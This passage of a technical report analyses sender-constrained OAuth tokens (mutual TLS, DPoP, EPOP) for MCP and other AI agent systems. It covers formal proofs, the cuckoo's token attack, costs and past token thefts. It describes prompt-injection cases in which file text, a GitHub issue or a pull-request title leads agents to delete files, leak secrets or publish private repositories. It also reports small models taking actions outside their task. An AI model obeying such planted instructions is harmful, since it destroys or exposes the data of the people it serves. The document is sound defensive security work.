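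An attacker can also make the agent's own software send the request from the right address. Cloud providers run a metadata service, reachable only from inside a customer's machine, that often supplies credentials to programs there. When a client connects to a new MCP server, it fetches several addresses that the server supplies, including the authorization server's. Model Context Protocol warns that a hostile server can supply the metadata service's address instead. The client then requests that address from inside the machine, and the reply, possibly with cloud credentials, may reach the attacker through an error message or a later login step.

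The guidance recommends that clients refuse to connect to private addresses and require HTTPS. An attacker's domain can point to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one a moment later, so checking once isn't enough. Clients also have to apply the same rules to redirects. For clients that run on servers, a proxy that blocks all outgoing requests to internal addresses is probably easier to get right than a check in every agent.

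### Revocation

A ticket server that checks tokens by itself will accept a revoked token until it expires, because the server is not notified of the revocation. It could check every token with the authorization server, but that adds a network request each time. Subramanian and Sengupta think this delay is acceptable in most cases. Dalugoda chose offline checking for his delegation records and gave them a default lifetime of 24 hours, though he suggests minutes where the risk is high.

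A middle course is to send out warnings. Kasselman and colleagues point to the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard through which systems notify one another of events such as the end of a session or a suspected token replay. A ticket server that receives such a signal must stop relying on cached decisions and tokens that are no longer valid. This lets the server check tokens by itself in normal times and still react within seconds or minutes once someone has noticed a theft.

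WorkOS, a vendor of login software, recommends choosing an authorization server that supports revocation, because it shortens the time a thief can use a stolen token. In a chain of agents, if Maria withdraws her permission, the server should revoke tokens 2 and 3 as well as the first, so it must have recorded which token each of them came from. Without that record, tokens 2 and 3 will still expire within minutes because their lifetimes are short. The API key at the bank would keep working until someone replaced it.

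## What proofs, measurements and past incidents show

The case for binding has so far rested mostly on how the methods are designed. There are also three kinds of evidence that they work. Researchers have proved theorems about OAuth rules for banks, which use bound tokens. A few people have tested bound tokens in agent systems, and Google has used a related method to protect browser sessions. Past thefts are weaker evidence, because we can only reason about how they would have gone with bound tokens.

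The proofs support the claim that a thief can't use a bound token directly without the key. But while working on them, researchers found that a thief can sometimes get the token's rightful owner to use it on the thief's behalf.

### Proofs for banking software

The OpenID Foundation, a standards body, develops the Financial-grade API (FAPI), a set of rules for using OAuth in high-stakes settings, such as when a budgeting app reads a customer's bank account. The first version offered certificate-bound tokens and Token Binding for access that could change an account. The second, finalized as the *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile* (2025), requires every access token to be sender-constrained, by mutual TLS or DPoP.

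Fett, Hosseyni and Küsters (2019), in *An Extensive Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID Financial-grade API*, examined the first version of the API. They wrote a mathematical model of the browsers, clients and servers, and of an attacker who can build any message from what the attacker has seen but can't break cryptography. Then they tried to prove that this attacker could never reach an honest user's account. Several gaps in the proof revealed real attacks. They changed the protocol to stop those attacks and proved most of the security properties they wanted for the repaired version.

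In *Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID FAPI 2.0*, Hosseyni, Küsters and Würtele analyzed FAPI 2.0 at the OpenID Foundation's invitation, starting from the drafts of June 2022. The attacker in their model is unusually strong. It controls the network, can pose as any party and can send users links that they click. It can also read clients' requests to services, including the tokens and DPoP proofs in them, after the service has processed them. This ability reflects the working group's concern about leaked server logs. The attacker can also read the request that opens the authorization server's login page.

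Roughly, the main theorem means that an honest ticket server releases one of Maria's tickets only after receiving an access token that her authorization server issued for her and bound to some key. If that key belongs to an honest client, the attacker can't get the ticket, either directly or through that client. The theorem holds for any number of users, clients and servers, with any number of logins running at once.

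The theorem is strong evidence about tokens stolen from logs, for both mutual TLS and DPoP. For DPoP, it assumes that the service supplies nonces and accepts each one only once, which mutual TLS doesn't require. The theorem also assumes a defence against the attack described next.

### The cuckoo's token attack

The rules for the first version of FAPI stated that when access tokens are bound to a client, "the phished access tokens cannot be used". Fett, Hosseyni and Küsters showed that this was wrong, because a thief who can't use a stolen token directly may be able to make the client it belongs to use it.

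Suppose a hosted support assistant serves many companies and uses one private key for all of them. It also accepts logins through several authorization servers, one of which an attacker controls.

1. The attacker steals Maria's access token. It is bound to the assistant's key, so the ticket server would refuse it from the attacker.
2. The attacker opens the assistant as an ordinary user and chooses to log in through the attacker's own authorization server.
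3. That server skips the login and sends the browser back to the assistant with a code.
4. The assistant checks that the code came from the server it expected, which it did, and sends the code there to redeem it.
5. The attacker's server returns Maria's stolen token as if it were new.
6. The assistant presents the token to the ticket server and proves possession of its key. The token matches the key, so the ticket server returns Maria's tickets.
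7. The assistant shows them to the user of this session, who is the attacker.

Every signature in this attack is genuine. The issuer check that MCP added against mix-up attacks passes in step 4 because the assistant meant to use the attacker's server. The assistant also can't detect the stolen token, because OAuth clients must treat access tokens as opaque strings.

To prevent this attack, the client can tell the service which authorization server gave it the token, and the service can refuse the request if that server isn't the token's real issuer. The working group described this defence in the FAPI 2.0 text but left it optional because it judged that the attack needs a powerful attacker and doesn't apply to many systems. Clients also have no standard way to send the issuer's name. Hosseyni and colleagues used a simpler repair in their proof, where the client checks just before each request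 that the authorization server that supplied the token is the one that manages the requested data.

OpenID Foundation's *FAPI 2.0* calls the Cuckoo's Token attack theoretical and its requirements "a very high bar", and adds that if a token is not bound to a client, a thief needs only the stolen token. In the working group's discussion, Sakimura's *Decide on what to do for A. Cuckoo’s Token Attack*, Joseph Heenan understood the attack to require that the attacker persuade the client to add a malicious authorization server that the client believes the honest service trusts.

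A desktop agent is less exposed because it usually has one user and can have its own key, so an attacker can't just log in to Maria's copy. A hosted agent that shares one key among thousands of customers is much closer to the client in the example. Its operator could give each customer a separate key, so that Maria's token wouldn't match the key used in the attacker's session. MCP's login order also helps, because the client gets the authorization server's address from the ticket server's own document. An attacker's server therefore can't easily become an option for that service, provided the client records which authorization server belongs to which service.

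### Other ways around the binding

The two studies found several more attacks on systems with bound tokens. Three of these attacks require the client to have the wrong address for the authorization server's token endpoint, where it redeems codes. An attacker might cause this by tricking a developer into changing a setting.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token injection with a replayed ID token | A stolen token and a client with the wrong address | The client fetches the victim's data for the attacker | The server signs a hash of the access token into the ID token, and the client checks it |
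| Attacker token injection | A token for the attacker's own account and a client with the wrong address | The victim unknowingly works in the attacker's account | Clients must fetch the address from the authorization server's published description |
| Client impersonation | A client with the wrong address that logs in with signed documents, and a victim who follows a link | The attacker gets a new token bound to the attacker's own key | The same as for attacker token injection |
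| DPoP proof replay | A copied request with its proof | The attacker fetches the victim's data directly | Single-use nonces from the service |

An ID token is a signed statement from the authorization server that tells the client who logged in.

In attacker token injection, the attacker wants to receive new data rather than read existing data. If Maria's assistant saved a confidential report while connected to the attacker's storage account, the attacker could open the report. Binding doesn't prevent this, because the token is for the attacker's account and is properly bound to the honest assistant.

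Client impersonation instead exploits the short signed document that the client uses to log in to the authorization server. The attacker collects two unused ones at the false address and uses them to pose as the client and obtain a token for the victim's data. The victim logs in at the real authorization server and approves the client they meant to approve, but the server then binds the new token to a key the attacker chose.

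An attacker can replay a DPoP proof in two ways. The first is to copy a request after the service has answered it and send it again, which single-use nonces stop. The second is to block the original request and send the copy in its place, so the service receives it only once and has no repeat to detect. The working group responded by stating its assumption that requests leak only after the service has processed them, which is true of server logs but not of every leak. Hosseyni and colleagues note that neither attack works against tokens bound by mutual TLS, because the attacker can't open a connection with the client's key, and this is the clearest security advantage for mutual TLS in either study.

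### Where the proofs stop

The theorem does not cover a client whose key the attacker has stolen, since that client no longer counts as honest. It also applies only to what is in the model, which includes browsers, clients, authorization servers and services, but no gateway that ends the TLS connection and passes the certificate on in a header. The model treats TLS as a secure channel and leaves out its details, so the theorem does not rule out flaws such as the session resumption bug in nginx.

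Two other omissions matter for agents. The model has no refresh tokens, though its access tokens never expire, which gives the attacker some of the same opportunities. It also excludes desktop applications that receive login codes at a plain localhost address, as many coding agents do.

A deeper mismatch is that an honest client in the formal model gives data only to the user of the current session. An AI agent misled by a prompt injection may give it to someone else, and no proof about OAuth can rule that out.

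Hosseyni and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand, in more than 20 intermediate steps, and no computer has checked them. A later discovery shows that their model may also be stricter than the real rules. IETF's *JWT Client Auth Updates* (2026) reports that the same three researchers found a flaw in several OAuth and OpenID specifications and disclosed it to the OAuth group in January 2025. When a client logs in with a signed document, it names the server the document is for, but the specifications were vague about what that name should be. According to IETF's *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (2026), a malicious authorization server may therefore be able to obtain a client's login credentials and use them. The proofs didn't reveal the flaw because the FAPI 2.0 model had every client put the same kind of name in the document. A client that logs in by mutual TLS sends no such document, so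 the flaw shouldn't affect it.

### Tests with agents

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, April 2025) was one of the first working tests of a similar idea with AI agents. Its agents talk to each other over mutual TLS, and a central service called the Provider keeps a register of agents and their owners' rules about who may contact them. When a calendar agent tries to contact another one, the Provider checks the rules and gives it a one-time key. The receiving agent then issues a token that names the calling agent's public key and has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. This token has the same purpose as the certificate-bound token of RFC 8705, though the two are different.

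The researchers wrote eight hostile agents and ran them against the system. One used a stolen token that the victim had issued to a different agent. The victim detected that the key named in the token wasn't the caller's and closed the connection. The system also refused agents with no certificate, no token, an expired token or a copied identity, as well as agents that broke the contact rules or tried to register themselves.

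The eighth agent held a valid token and got in, as expected. It could do harm only until the token expired or ran out of requests. The same is true of an accomplice who receives an agent's tokens and all its keys, because the accomplice can do whatever that agent could. These tests confirm that the software works as its designers intended, but they are weaker evidence of what an outsider might find, because the designers also chose the attacks.

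The limit on requests creates a trade-off that the researchers put into a formula. If an agent sends *m* requests and each token covers *q* of them, the added time is

(*r* + *c*) × ⌈*m*/*q*⌉

where *r* is the time for a round trip to the Provider, *c* is the time for the cryptography (they measured 7 milliseconds), and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose that the round trip takes 150 milliseconds and the agent sends 100 requests. With 10 requests per token, the total is 1.57 seconds, or about 16 milliseconds per request. With 100 requests per token it falls to 0.157 seconds, but a thief who has the token and its keys can then make 100 requests instead of 10.

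In practice the delay hardly mattered. SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each task when the two agents and the Provider were on three different continents. That was a 0.6% increase for the quickest task, an expense report, which took about 28 seconds without SAGA. The agents spent nearly all of the task time waiting for the language model. The 0.165 seconds covers the whole system, including the Provider, so it doesn't show how much of the delay came from binding.

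Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested bound tokens against misled agents. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of a file, and text in the file tells the model to delete it. Hagverdiyev let the model choose its next action once, then sent that request to four versions of the service. One accepted a token with broad permissions. The other three accepted only tokens limited to the task's actions and files. Of these, one used the limits alone, one added DPoP, and one added a separate program that checks each request against a policy.

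Across 128 scenarios, five small models chose an action outside the task 2,054 times in about 6,400 attempts. The service with the broad token carried out 1,649 of these actions, and the other three services carried out none. Under the broad token, 8.9% to 37.8% of attempts ended in harm, depending on the model. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, so these rates are weak evidence about the best current agents.

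Adding DPoP to the limits prevented no further harm, because the limits alone had already stopped everything the experiment counted as harm. The experiment did not test a broad token with DPoP. That combination would almost certainly have let through the same 1,649 actions, because the agent's own software signs whatever request the model has chosen. In separate checks, the DPoP version worked as intended, refusing a stolen token without the key, a proof made with the wrong key, a repeated proof, and proofs with the wrong method, address or token hash.

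In Hagverdiyev's measurements, requests with DPoP took a median of 1.31 to 1.76 milliseconds, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 for the broad token. The service checked permissions first and refused many requests before checking the proof, so the lower times don't show that checking signatures saves time.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of real agent deployments with and without bound tokens. It would be hard to do well because thefts of bearer tokens can go unnoticed. A service that refuses a stolen bound token can log the failure, but one that accepts a stolen bearer token records an ordinary request. A fair study would have to find those thefts some other way, perhaps by planting tokens for thieves to steal.

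### Cookies tied to a device

The nearest field evidence comes from browsers used by people. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes a feature now in Chrome that ties a website's login session to the computer where it began. When the user logs in, Chrome has the computer's security chip create a key pair for that session. The website issues a short-lived cookie and, before renewing it, requires proof that Chrome still has access to the private key. A thief who copies the cookie can use it until it expires, but can't renew it.

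This protection is weaker than a certificate-bound token, which a thief can't use directly, because the cookie itself is still a bearer credential and only its renewal depends on the key. Malware that stays on the computer could also copy each new cookie as it arrives. But a website can adopt the method by adding two addresses, one for registering the key and one for renewing the cookie, while the rest of the site works as before.

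Google used an early version of Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) for about a year before releasing the feature to Chrome users on Windows in April 2026. DBSC has been on by default for Google Workspace users in Chrome on Windows since 28 May, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Ackerman and colleagues report "a significant reduction in session theft" for the protected sessions.

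The drop in thefts that Google reports is encouraging, but Google gives no figure and doesn't explain how it counted thefts or what it compared the protected sessions with. Users with newer computers and up-to-date browsers might suffer fewer thefts anyway. Thieves may also have moved on to unprotected accounts, in which case the drop is real for the protected users but smaller overall. Google also has an incentive to present its own feature well. Still, it sees an enormous number of sessions and attacks, so its observation deserves some weight.

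Ackerman and colleagues also write that no software on any operating system can reliably stop malware from copying cookies, because the malware can read the browser's files and memory. Google is still exploring software-held keys for devices without a security chip, though these keys would be much weaker against such malware.

### Would binding have stopped past thefts?

The table gives the likely result of these thefts if the tokens had been bound, for each place where the key might have been. These results are inferences, since nobody has repeated the thefts against bound tokens. They assume that the service would have checked the binding on every request.

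| Theft | Key beside the token | Key in a separate process | Key in hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift's customer tokens | Probably not stopped | Probably stopped, unless the intruder could reach that process | Use from elsewhere stopped; an intruder inside the cloud account might still request signatures |
| Mitiga's demonstration | Not stopped | Probably not stopped under the developer's own account | Use from elsewhere stopped, but not requests from the laptop |
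| Claude login cookies | Not stopped | Uncertain, because malware can read memory | Mostly stopped, once any copied cookie had expired |

If Drift's tokens had been sender-constrained, the intruder's requests from outside Drift's systems would have failed without Drift's private key. But Drift kept hundreds of customers' tokens in one cloud account and could easily have kept the key there too, in which case the intruder would have stolen both. Moving the key to a separate process or a hardware-backed signing service would have helped only if the stolen AWS access didn't also allow its use. The intruder would then have had to work from inside Drift's systems, where Salesloft had a better chance of noticing and could have ended the theft by closing one account. Sender-constrained tokens would not have protected customers who had connected Drift with API keys.

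Okta reported in September 2025 that someone had tried to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce system and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. The best direct evidence from this campaign therefore favours address limits, a simpler control that customers could set up without any change to Drift's tokens. The campaign doesn't show how well binding would have worked, because the tokens weren't bound.

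In the Mitiga case, a sender-constrained token captured at the proxy would have been useless without its key, but the attacker's code ran under the developer's account and could have copied a key kept in a file. Keeping the key in a separate process under the same account would have added little protection, because the code that rewrote Claude Code's settings could probably have rewritten that process's settings too, or used it to sign.

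If the key had been in a security chip, the attacker couldn't have used the captured token from other computers, which Mitiga did when it gave the token to Claude. But the planted script ran every time Claude Code started, so the attacker could still have sent requests from the laptop. The chip would therefore have made the attack slower and easier to trace, but wouldn't have fully prevented it.

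*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a design that might do better. A signing program outside the agent's account holds a separate hardware key for each service. The software that runs the agent, not the model, sends the signer the address it is connected to. If someone redirected the agent to a proxy, the signer would have no key for that address and the login would fail. The signer also rejects requests from programs it didn't start itself, though Ganesan concedes that this is hard to check on some systems. Ganesan hasn't built a full version and argues for its security only informally.

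Of these incidents, the theft of Claude cookies is the one hardware would most likely have stopped, because it resembles the thefts that Google's feature is meant to prevent. Ackerman and colleagues give LummaC2 as an example of the malware behind such thefts, and Anthropic listed Lumma among the families that hit its users. A thief who copied a device-bound cookie and ran Claude from another computer would soon have lost access, unless the malware remained on the original device and sent new cookies. The feature wouldn't have protected the tokens that Claude Code keeps in its own files, since the browser doesn't manage them.

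Ganesan collects five further sets of incidents from 2025 and 2026, and binding would have made less difference in some of them. In one, a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. The agent used its own token throughout, so it would have signed each request even if the token had been bound to a key in hardware. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak.

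In another case, called Comment and Control, the title of a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) led several coding agents to leak the secrets in their environment. If those secrets had been tokens bound to keys stored elsewhere, the leaked copies would have been useless. If the keys had been in the same environment, the agents could have leaked them too.

Sender-constrained tokens would have been only a partial defense against the Shai-Hulud worm, which stole tokens for GitHub and for npm, a public library of software packages, and used them to publish infected versions of its victims' packages. Ganesan blames long-lived tokens that worked from any machine. Binding would have stopped the stolen tokens from working on other machines, but a worm already runs on its victim's computer and can publish from there. To stop that, Ganesan would require a person to approve each publication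 on a separate device, with a signature that covers only that action.

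## What agent protocols and services support, and what binding costs to run

To bind a token, the authorization server has to tie it to a key, the client has to prove that it holds the key, and the service has to check the proof. If any of these steps is missing, a stolen token still works. An agent's developers usually control only the client, so they depend on what the standards require of the authorization server and the service.

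### What the standards require

The OAuth security advice by Lodderstedt and colleagues says only that authorization servers and services "should" bind access tokens. It accepts that a system's architecture or performance needs may rule binding out, so a company with such a reason can follow the advice and still use bearer tokens.

FAPI 2.0, the profile for banks, makes binding mandatory for both authorization servers and services (OpenID Foundation, 2025). A company that adapts the profile can't drop this requirement and still comply.

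| | OAuth security advice (RFC 9700) | FAPI 2.0 | MCP, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding access tokens | Should | Must | No rule of its own |
| Refresh tokens of public clients | Must bind or rotate | Doesn't allow public clients | Must rotate |
| Client login with a private key | Recommended | Must | One of two options in an extension |

FAPI 2.0 forbids routine rotation of refresh tokens because an honest client can be locked out if the reply carrying its new token is lost. The OpenID Foundation's *Implementer's Guide* considers rotation unnecessary when clients authenticate and their tokens are bound. MCP requires rotation for public clients, which doesn't contradict FAPI 2.0 because the two rules cover different clients. But MCP requires it even when the token is bound, whereas the general OAuth advice lets an authorization server that binds a coding agent's refresh token stop rotating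 it.

An ordinary MCP client probably couldn't log in to a company's MCP servers if the company applied FAPI 2.0 to them. FAPI 2.0 requires the client to send the details of each login directly to the authorization server before opening the browser, and the server must refuse logins that skip this step. The standard for that step isn't among those MCP bases its authorization on. FAPI 2.0 is therefore a realistic option only for a company that also builds or adapts the clients.

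### Does MCP recommend DPoP?

The main authorization page in the July revision of the Model Context Protocol does not yet mention DPoP or mutual TLS. The companion security page calls for secure token storage, short-lived access tokens and refresh token rotation.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) could still recommend binding by reference to other documents. It requires implementers to follow the security practices in OAuth 2.1, a draft revision of OAuth, and Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote that OAuth 2.1 would incorporate their recommendations. That would make binding a recommendation in MCP too, but not a requirement, because developers could still use any exceptions that the practices allow. The recommendation would also be two documents away from the page that most developers read.

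The July text happens to suit mutual TLS better than DPoP. An MCP client must send its token after the word "Bearer". Certificate-bound tokens also go after "Bearer", so a company can use them with MCP today without breaking any rule. A DPoP token goes after the word "DPoP", so a client can't fully follow both standards until MCP changes its requirement.

Model Context Protocol's two official authorization extensions, both opt-in for clients, don't fill the gap. One lets a company's identity provider decide which MCP servers its employees may use. The other is for programs that run without a user, such as the nightly job that sorts tickets. The protocol's sample code lets such a program log in with either a client secret or a private key. The private key is much better, but it protects only the login, not the access token that comes back.

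The word "bound" also has another meaning in accounts of the July revision. Descope, a vendor of login software, writes that registered credentials are now bound to the authorization server that issued them. A client must therefore register again if a service moves to a new authorization server, but this kind of binding does not involve private keys. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* also lists "credential binding" among the improvements. Hurried readers could easily take this wording to mean that MCP now has sender-constrained tokens.

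In August, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced plans to finalize DPoP and drive its adoption. In the November version of its roadmap, Model Context Protocol (2026) assigns this work to a working group that is still forming, and says the roadmap isn't a firm commitment. The next release of MCP is due on 30 March 2027, and its contents must be final by mid-January. The newest entries in the list of accepted and final proposals date from October, and none of them concerns DPoP or mutual TLS. The authorization page in the draft of the next revision doesn't mention bound tokens. DPoP support therefore looks unlikely in the March release of the core protocol, though an extension could follow its own schedule.

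A2A leaves credentials to the agents, at least in an older version of its documentation. Two companies whose agents call each other can therefore agree to use bound tokens, but only if the token issuer can bind them and the receiving agent's software can check them.

### What providers and services accept

Auth0, a widely used identity provider, can already bind access tokens to client certificates through mutual TLS. It offers DPoP only in early access, which customers have to request. Auth0 considers mutual TLS typical for server software that can store a private key safely, and DPoP suitable for browser and mobile applications. A hosted support agent would fit the description for mutual TLS. A coding agent on a laptop is closer to a browser or mobile application, so it would need DPoP, which isn't yet generally available.

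Both the identity provider and the server receiving the token have to support binding. Auth0 puts the certificate's hash in the token, but the ticket server has to compare that hash with the certificate on its own connection. If a customer turns the feature on but forgets that check, a thief can still use a stolen token.

Some vendors have added DPoP to MCP connections without waiting for a common standard. Frontegg publishes an add-on for MCP's SDK that replaces the usual HTTP connection with one that adds DPoP proofs. Its example doesn't need a common standard because it connects to Frontegg's own gateway, so Frontegg supplies the software at both ends. The same client may not be able to use DPoP with another company's MCP server.

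Past incidents give a rough idea of whether the services that agents call enforce token binding. In 2025, Salesforce accepted Drift's stolen tokens from addresses unconnected to Drift. Atlassian accepted the token that Mitiga captured in its 2026 demonstration. Salesforce and Atlassian are large companies with security teams, so smaller services are unlikely to do much better.

The November roadmap says that existing MCP servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens". This is a judgement, not a count, but the maintainers are well placed to make it. None of the binding methods covers an API key, so many servers will have to adopt OAuth before they can bind tokens. The number of connections to convert is probably growing quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported in July that monthly downloads of MCP's software kits had quadrupled that year.

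### Certificates and connections

Most of the work of running mutual TLS is in handling certificates. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of its agents all day, each calling five services, and that certificates and access tokens both last an hour. The agents need at least 24,000 certificates and 120,000 access tokens a day. If the company replaces every certificate after half an hour, to leave a margin for faults, both numbers double, because each new certificate makes the old tokens useless on new connections.

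Even 240,000 tokens a day is fewer than three a second, which an authorization server should be able to handle. A more serious problem is that agents depend on the system that issues certificates, and if it fails, they start losing access to everything within the hour. The OpenID Foundation describes a similar trade-off for short-lived tokens, which put more load on the authorization server and make services more dependent on it. A DPoP key needs no certificate, so only the authorization server has to keep working.

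Mutual TLS can also require more connections. A client can normally send many users' tokens over one connection, but a certificate-bound token works only on a connection opened with the certificate it is bound to. A hosted assistant with 2,000 business customers and a certificate for each would need a separate connection to every service for each customer. With DPoP, it could keep 2,000 keys and still share a few connections.

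The main reason to separate customers' keys is the cuckoo's token attack, in which a malicious authorization server gives a client somebody else's stolen token. The OpenID Foundation suggests a defence that needs fewer keys: using a different key for each authorization server. Maria's stolen token would be bound to the key the assistant uses with her authorization server. The assistant would use another key in the attacker's session, so the ticket server would reject the token. An assistant that deals with a dozen authorization servers would then need 12 certificates instead of 2,000. This doesn't separate customers who share an authorization server, but stopping this attack doesn't require that.

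Gateways add work under either method. With mutual TLS, operators have to make sure that the gateway passes on the client's certificate and removes forged ones. With DPoP, every gateway has to forward the extra header that holds the proof. Ambekar (2026) writes in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* that many gateways drop unfamiliar headers by default, but gives no figures.

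Mutual TLS is harder still with serverless hosting, where a cloud provider starts copies of a program when requests arrive and stops them when they aren't needed. The TLS connection usually ends at the provider's gateway, so the program gets the client's certificate only if the provider passes it on. When an agent hosted this way acts as the client, each new copy needs a key and a certificate before its first call, then a full handshake with each service.

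The proofs themselves added little delay in the tests with agents, and they also add little data. Ambekar calculated the combined size of an access token and its DPoP proof for several formats. The smallest pair, a short opaque token with a modern elliptic-curve signature, was 599 bytes. The largest, a readable token with older RSA signatures on both parts, was 1,936 bytes. Over 1,000 requests, the total is 0.6 to 1.9 megabytes before compression. The signature algorithm affects the size more than the binding method does.

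### Clock errors and replay caches

A DPoP proof includes its creation time, so the client's clock has to be roughly right. The OpenID Foundation reports that a clock error of a few hundred milliseconds can make a server reject a signed document as dated in the future. FAPI 2.0 therefore requires authorization servers to accept timestamps up to 10 seconds ahead and reject those more than 60 seconds ahead. Some groups of companies needed to allow 30 seconds to eliminate the problem. The 60-second limit exists because developers who get too many false rejections may turn the check off altogether.

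A client on a personal computer can correct for a wrong clock by reading the date in the server's replies. A mutual TLS signature has no timestamp, but certificates have a start date, and a server whose clock runs slow may refuse a certificate that is a few seconds old. Issuers can avoid this by setting the start date slightly in the past.

A service that refuses repeated proofs can forget an identifier once the proof would be too old anyway. The number it has to remember is

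*n* = *r* × (*a* + *f*)

where *r* is the number of requests per second, *a* is the greatest age in seconds that it accepts, and *f* is how far ahead of its own clock a timestamp may be. A ticket server that gets 2,000 requests a second and accepts proofs up to 60 seconds old and 10 seconds ahead has to remember 140,000 identifiers. At 16 bytes each, they take up a little over 2 megabytes.

Sharing the list of used proofs is harder than storing it. If the ticket server runs as many copies, they all have to check the same list, which adds a network request to every tool call. The operator also has to decide whether to refuse all requests when the list is unavailable, which stops the agents, or accept them, which lets replays through.

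MCP's July revision removed sessions so that a server can run as many copies as it needs without shared state. A strict replay check brings shared state back. The OpenID Foundation acknowledges that defences against replay can add complexity or reduce performance or scalability, and that many companies may not need them, because an attacker must be able to read requests and their proofs to replay them. One alternative it gives is mutual TLS.

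A company that wants DPoP without a shared list of used proofs can have its server issue short-lived nonces, so that a thief can replay a proof only while its nonce is valid. Many companies would accept the risk of a 30-second window for reading tickets. For refunds, the service can keep a much smaller list for that operation alone, or require each refund to have its own identifier and refuse duplicates.

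### Connections that don't use HTTP

Agents also communicate through systems that weren't built on HTTP, such as Kafka and MQTT, which carries messages between small devices. A DPoP proof includes the HTTP method and URL of a request, and these systems have neither.

Mutual TLS is less tied to the web, since programs can also connect to Kafka and MQTT servers over TLS. In principle, such a server can compare the client's certificate with the hash in the token, if its software includes that check. This protects only the connection to the server, so a program that later reads the message from Kafka gets no proof of who sent it.

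Local MCP servers have no TLS connection to the client and no HTTP headers. Binding would achieve little between two programs running under the same account, but it is more useful where the local server calls an outside service with a credential from its environment. The November roadmap proposes running HTTP over the local connection, which would at least let developers write one authorization mechanism for local and remote servers.

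Ambekar, an engineer at eBay, has proposed Enveloped Proof of Possession (EPOP) for all these connections. It puts the access token inside the proof.

1. The client gets an access token tied to its public key, as with DPoP.
2. For each request, it writes a short document that contains the token, a unique identifier and the time. It can add the target and the action, such as "urn:kafka:cluster:orders-topic" and "Produce".
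3. It signs the document with its private key and sends it as a single credential.
4. The service checks the signature, the time, the identifier and any target or action. Then it takes out the access token and checks that the key matches.

A gateway that forwards the normal authorization header forwards the proof with it, which removes DPoP's problem with dropped headers. Before compression, the combined credential is 4–8% smaller than a DPoP pair if the token is opaque and 6–14% larger if it is readable. A client can switch to a new key while it refreshes its token. It uses the old key to sign a statement that names the new one, and the new key to sign the whole request, so a thief with only the refresh token can't substitute a key.

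EPOP replaces the server's nonce with a value that the client calculates for itself, to save the extra exchange of messages:

*T* = ⌊*t* / *X*⌋

*c* = HMAC(*k*, identifier ‖ *T*)

Here *t* is the current time and *X* is the length of a time step, for example 30 seconds. HMAC is a keyed hash, and ‖ joins two values. The server calculates the same value and accepts values from the current step and the steps just before and after it, so with 30-second steps a value lasts 30 to 60 seconds.

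This value is a poor replacement for a nonce. The key *k* comes from the client's public key and an optional "seed" that the server publishes, so the client can calculate values for later steps. Malware could therefore sign proofs in advance, which DPoP's nonces prevent. Ambekar recommends that servers change their seeds periodically, which limits how far ahead an attacker can prepare. Servers must also still remember identifiers, because the draft requires a replay cache despite describing its approach as "stateless proof validation".

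EPOP has two further gaps for agents. In its MCP example, the signature covers the action "tools/call" but not the tool's name or arguments, so a dishonest gateway could still change them, as it could with DPoP. The draft also leaves out the OAuth method that a program uses to request a token in its own name, so the nightly job couldn't use EPOP to get one.

The case against DPoP is also a little overstated. gRPC, a common way for programs to call one another's functions, normally runs over HTTP, so its requests have a method and an address to sign, but Ambekar lists it among the systems that DPoP doesn't suit.

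EPOP is an individual proposal to the IETF, and its current version expires on 24 January 2027. *Application-Agnostic Demonstration Proof of Possession (DPoP) Framework* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) also proposes extending DPoP beyond HTTP, so the need seems real even if neither design succeeds. For now, a company that uses Kafka or MQTT inside its own network would do better with mutual TLS, which its software may already support.

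### Services that still accept unbound tokens

A service can't switch to bound tokens all at once without cutting off clients that don't support them, so during the change it usually accepts both bound and unbound tokens. The table shows what a thief who has a stolen token but not the private key can do under each policy the ticket server might have.

| The ticket server's policy | Thief has a bound token | Thief has an unbound token |
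|---|---|---|
| Ignores binding | Works | Works |
| Checks binding if the token has one | Refused | Works |
| Requires binding on every token | Refused | Refused |

The second policy can look better than it is. If 45 of the company's 50 agents have moved to bound tokens, the company might report that it has protected 90% of its agents, but a thief needs only one token from the other five. If the token belongs to an agent that can read every ticket, the thief can read them too. The remaining five are quite likely to include such an agent, because the agents that are hardest to convert are often old ones with broad permissions.

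The authorization server can leave the same opening if it issues a bearer token to anyone who presents the client's secret without a key to bind the token to. Once a client has moved to bound tokens, the server has to refuse its requests for unbound ones.

A server that complies with FAPI 2.0 may still issue bearer tokens to clients that don't use the profile. According to the OpenID Foundation's *shall vs shall only*, the working group agreed that a compliant authorization server should be able to support logins outside the profile, though it didn't recommend this. A bank's services therefore can't assume that a token from a compliant server is bound. They have to check each token for a binding and refuse any without one.

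Each EPOP server publishes one of three settings: "disabled", "recommended" or "required". A server set to "recommended" also accepts requests without EPOP. This is risky because every EPOP credential contains the complete access token. A thief who copies a credential from a log can extract the token, and can use it as a bearer token unless the server refuses bound tokens that arrive without their signed envelope.

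A gateway that drops a header can "silently" remove DPoP's protection, as Ambekar complains, only if the service behind it falls back to accepting the token without the proof. If the service enforces DPoP, the request fails and somebody will investigate. An operator who then relaxes the check to get the agents working again is deliberately allowing that fallback.

Publishing the requirement would make the change easier to manage. EPOP has services announce their setting in a metadata document that MCP's authorization rules already require servers to provide. MCP could use the same document for DPoP, so clients would learn before login that they need a key. The operator can then count the requests that still arrive with unbound tokens, identify the agents sending them and set a date for refusing them. Before that date, it can already require bound tokens for some permissions. The ticket server,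 for example, could require them for refunds immediately and let older agents keep reading tickets with bearer tokens for a few more months.
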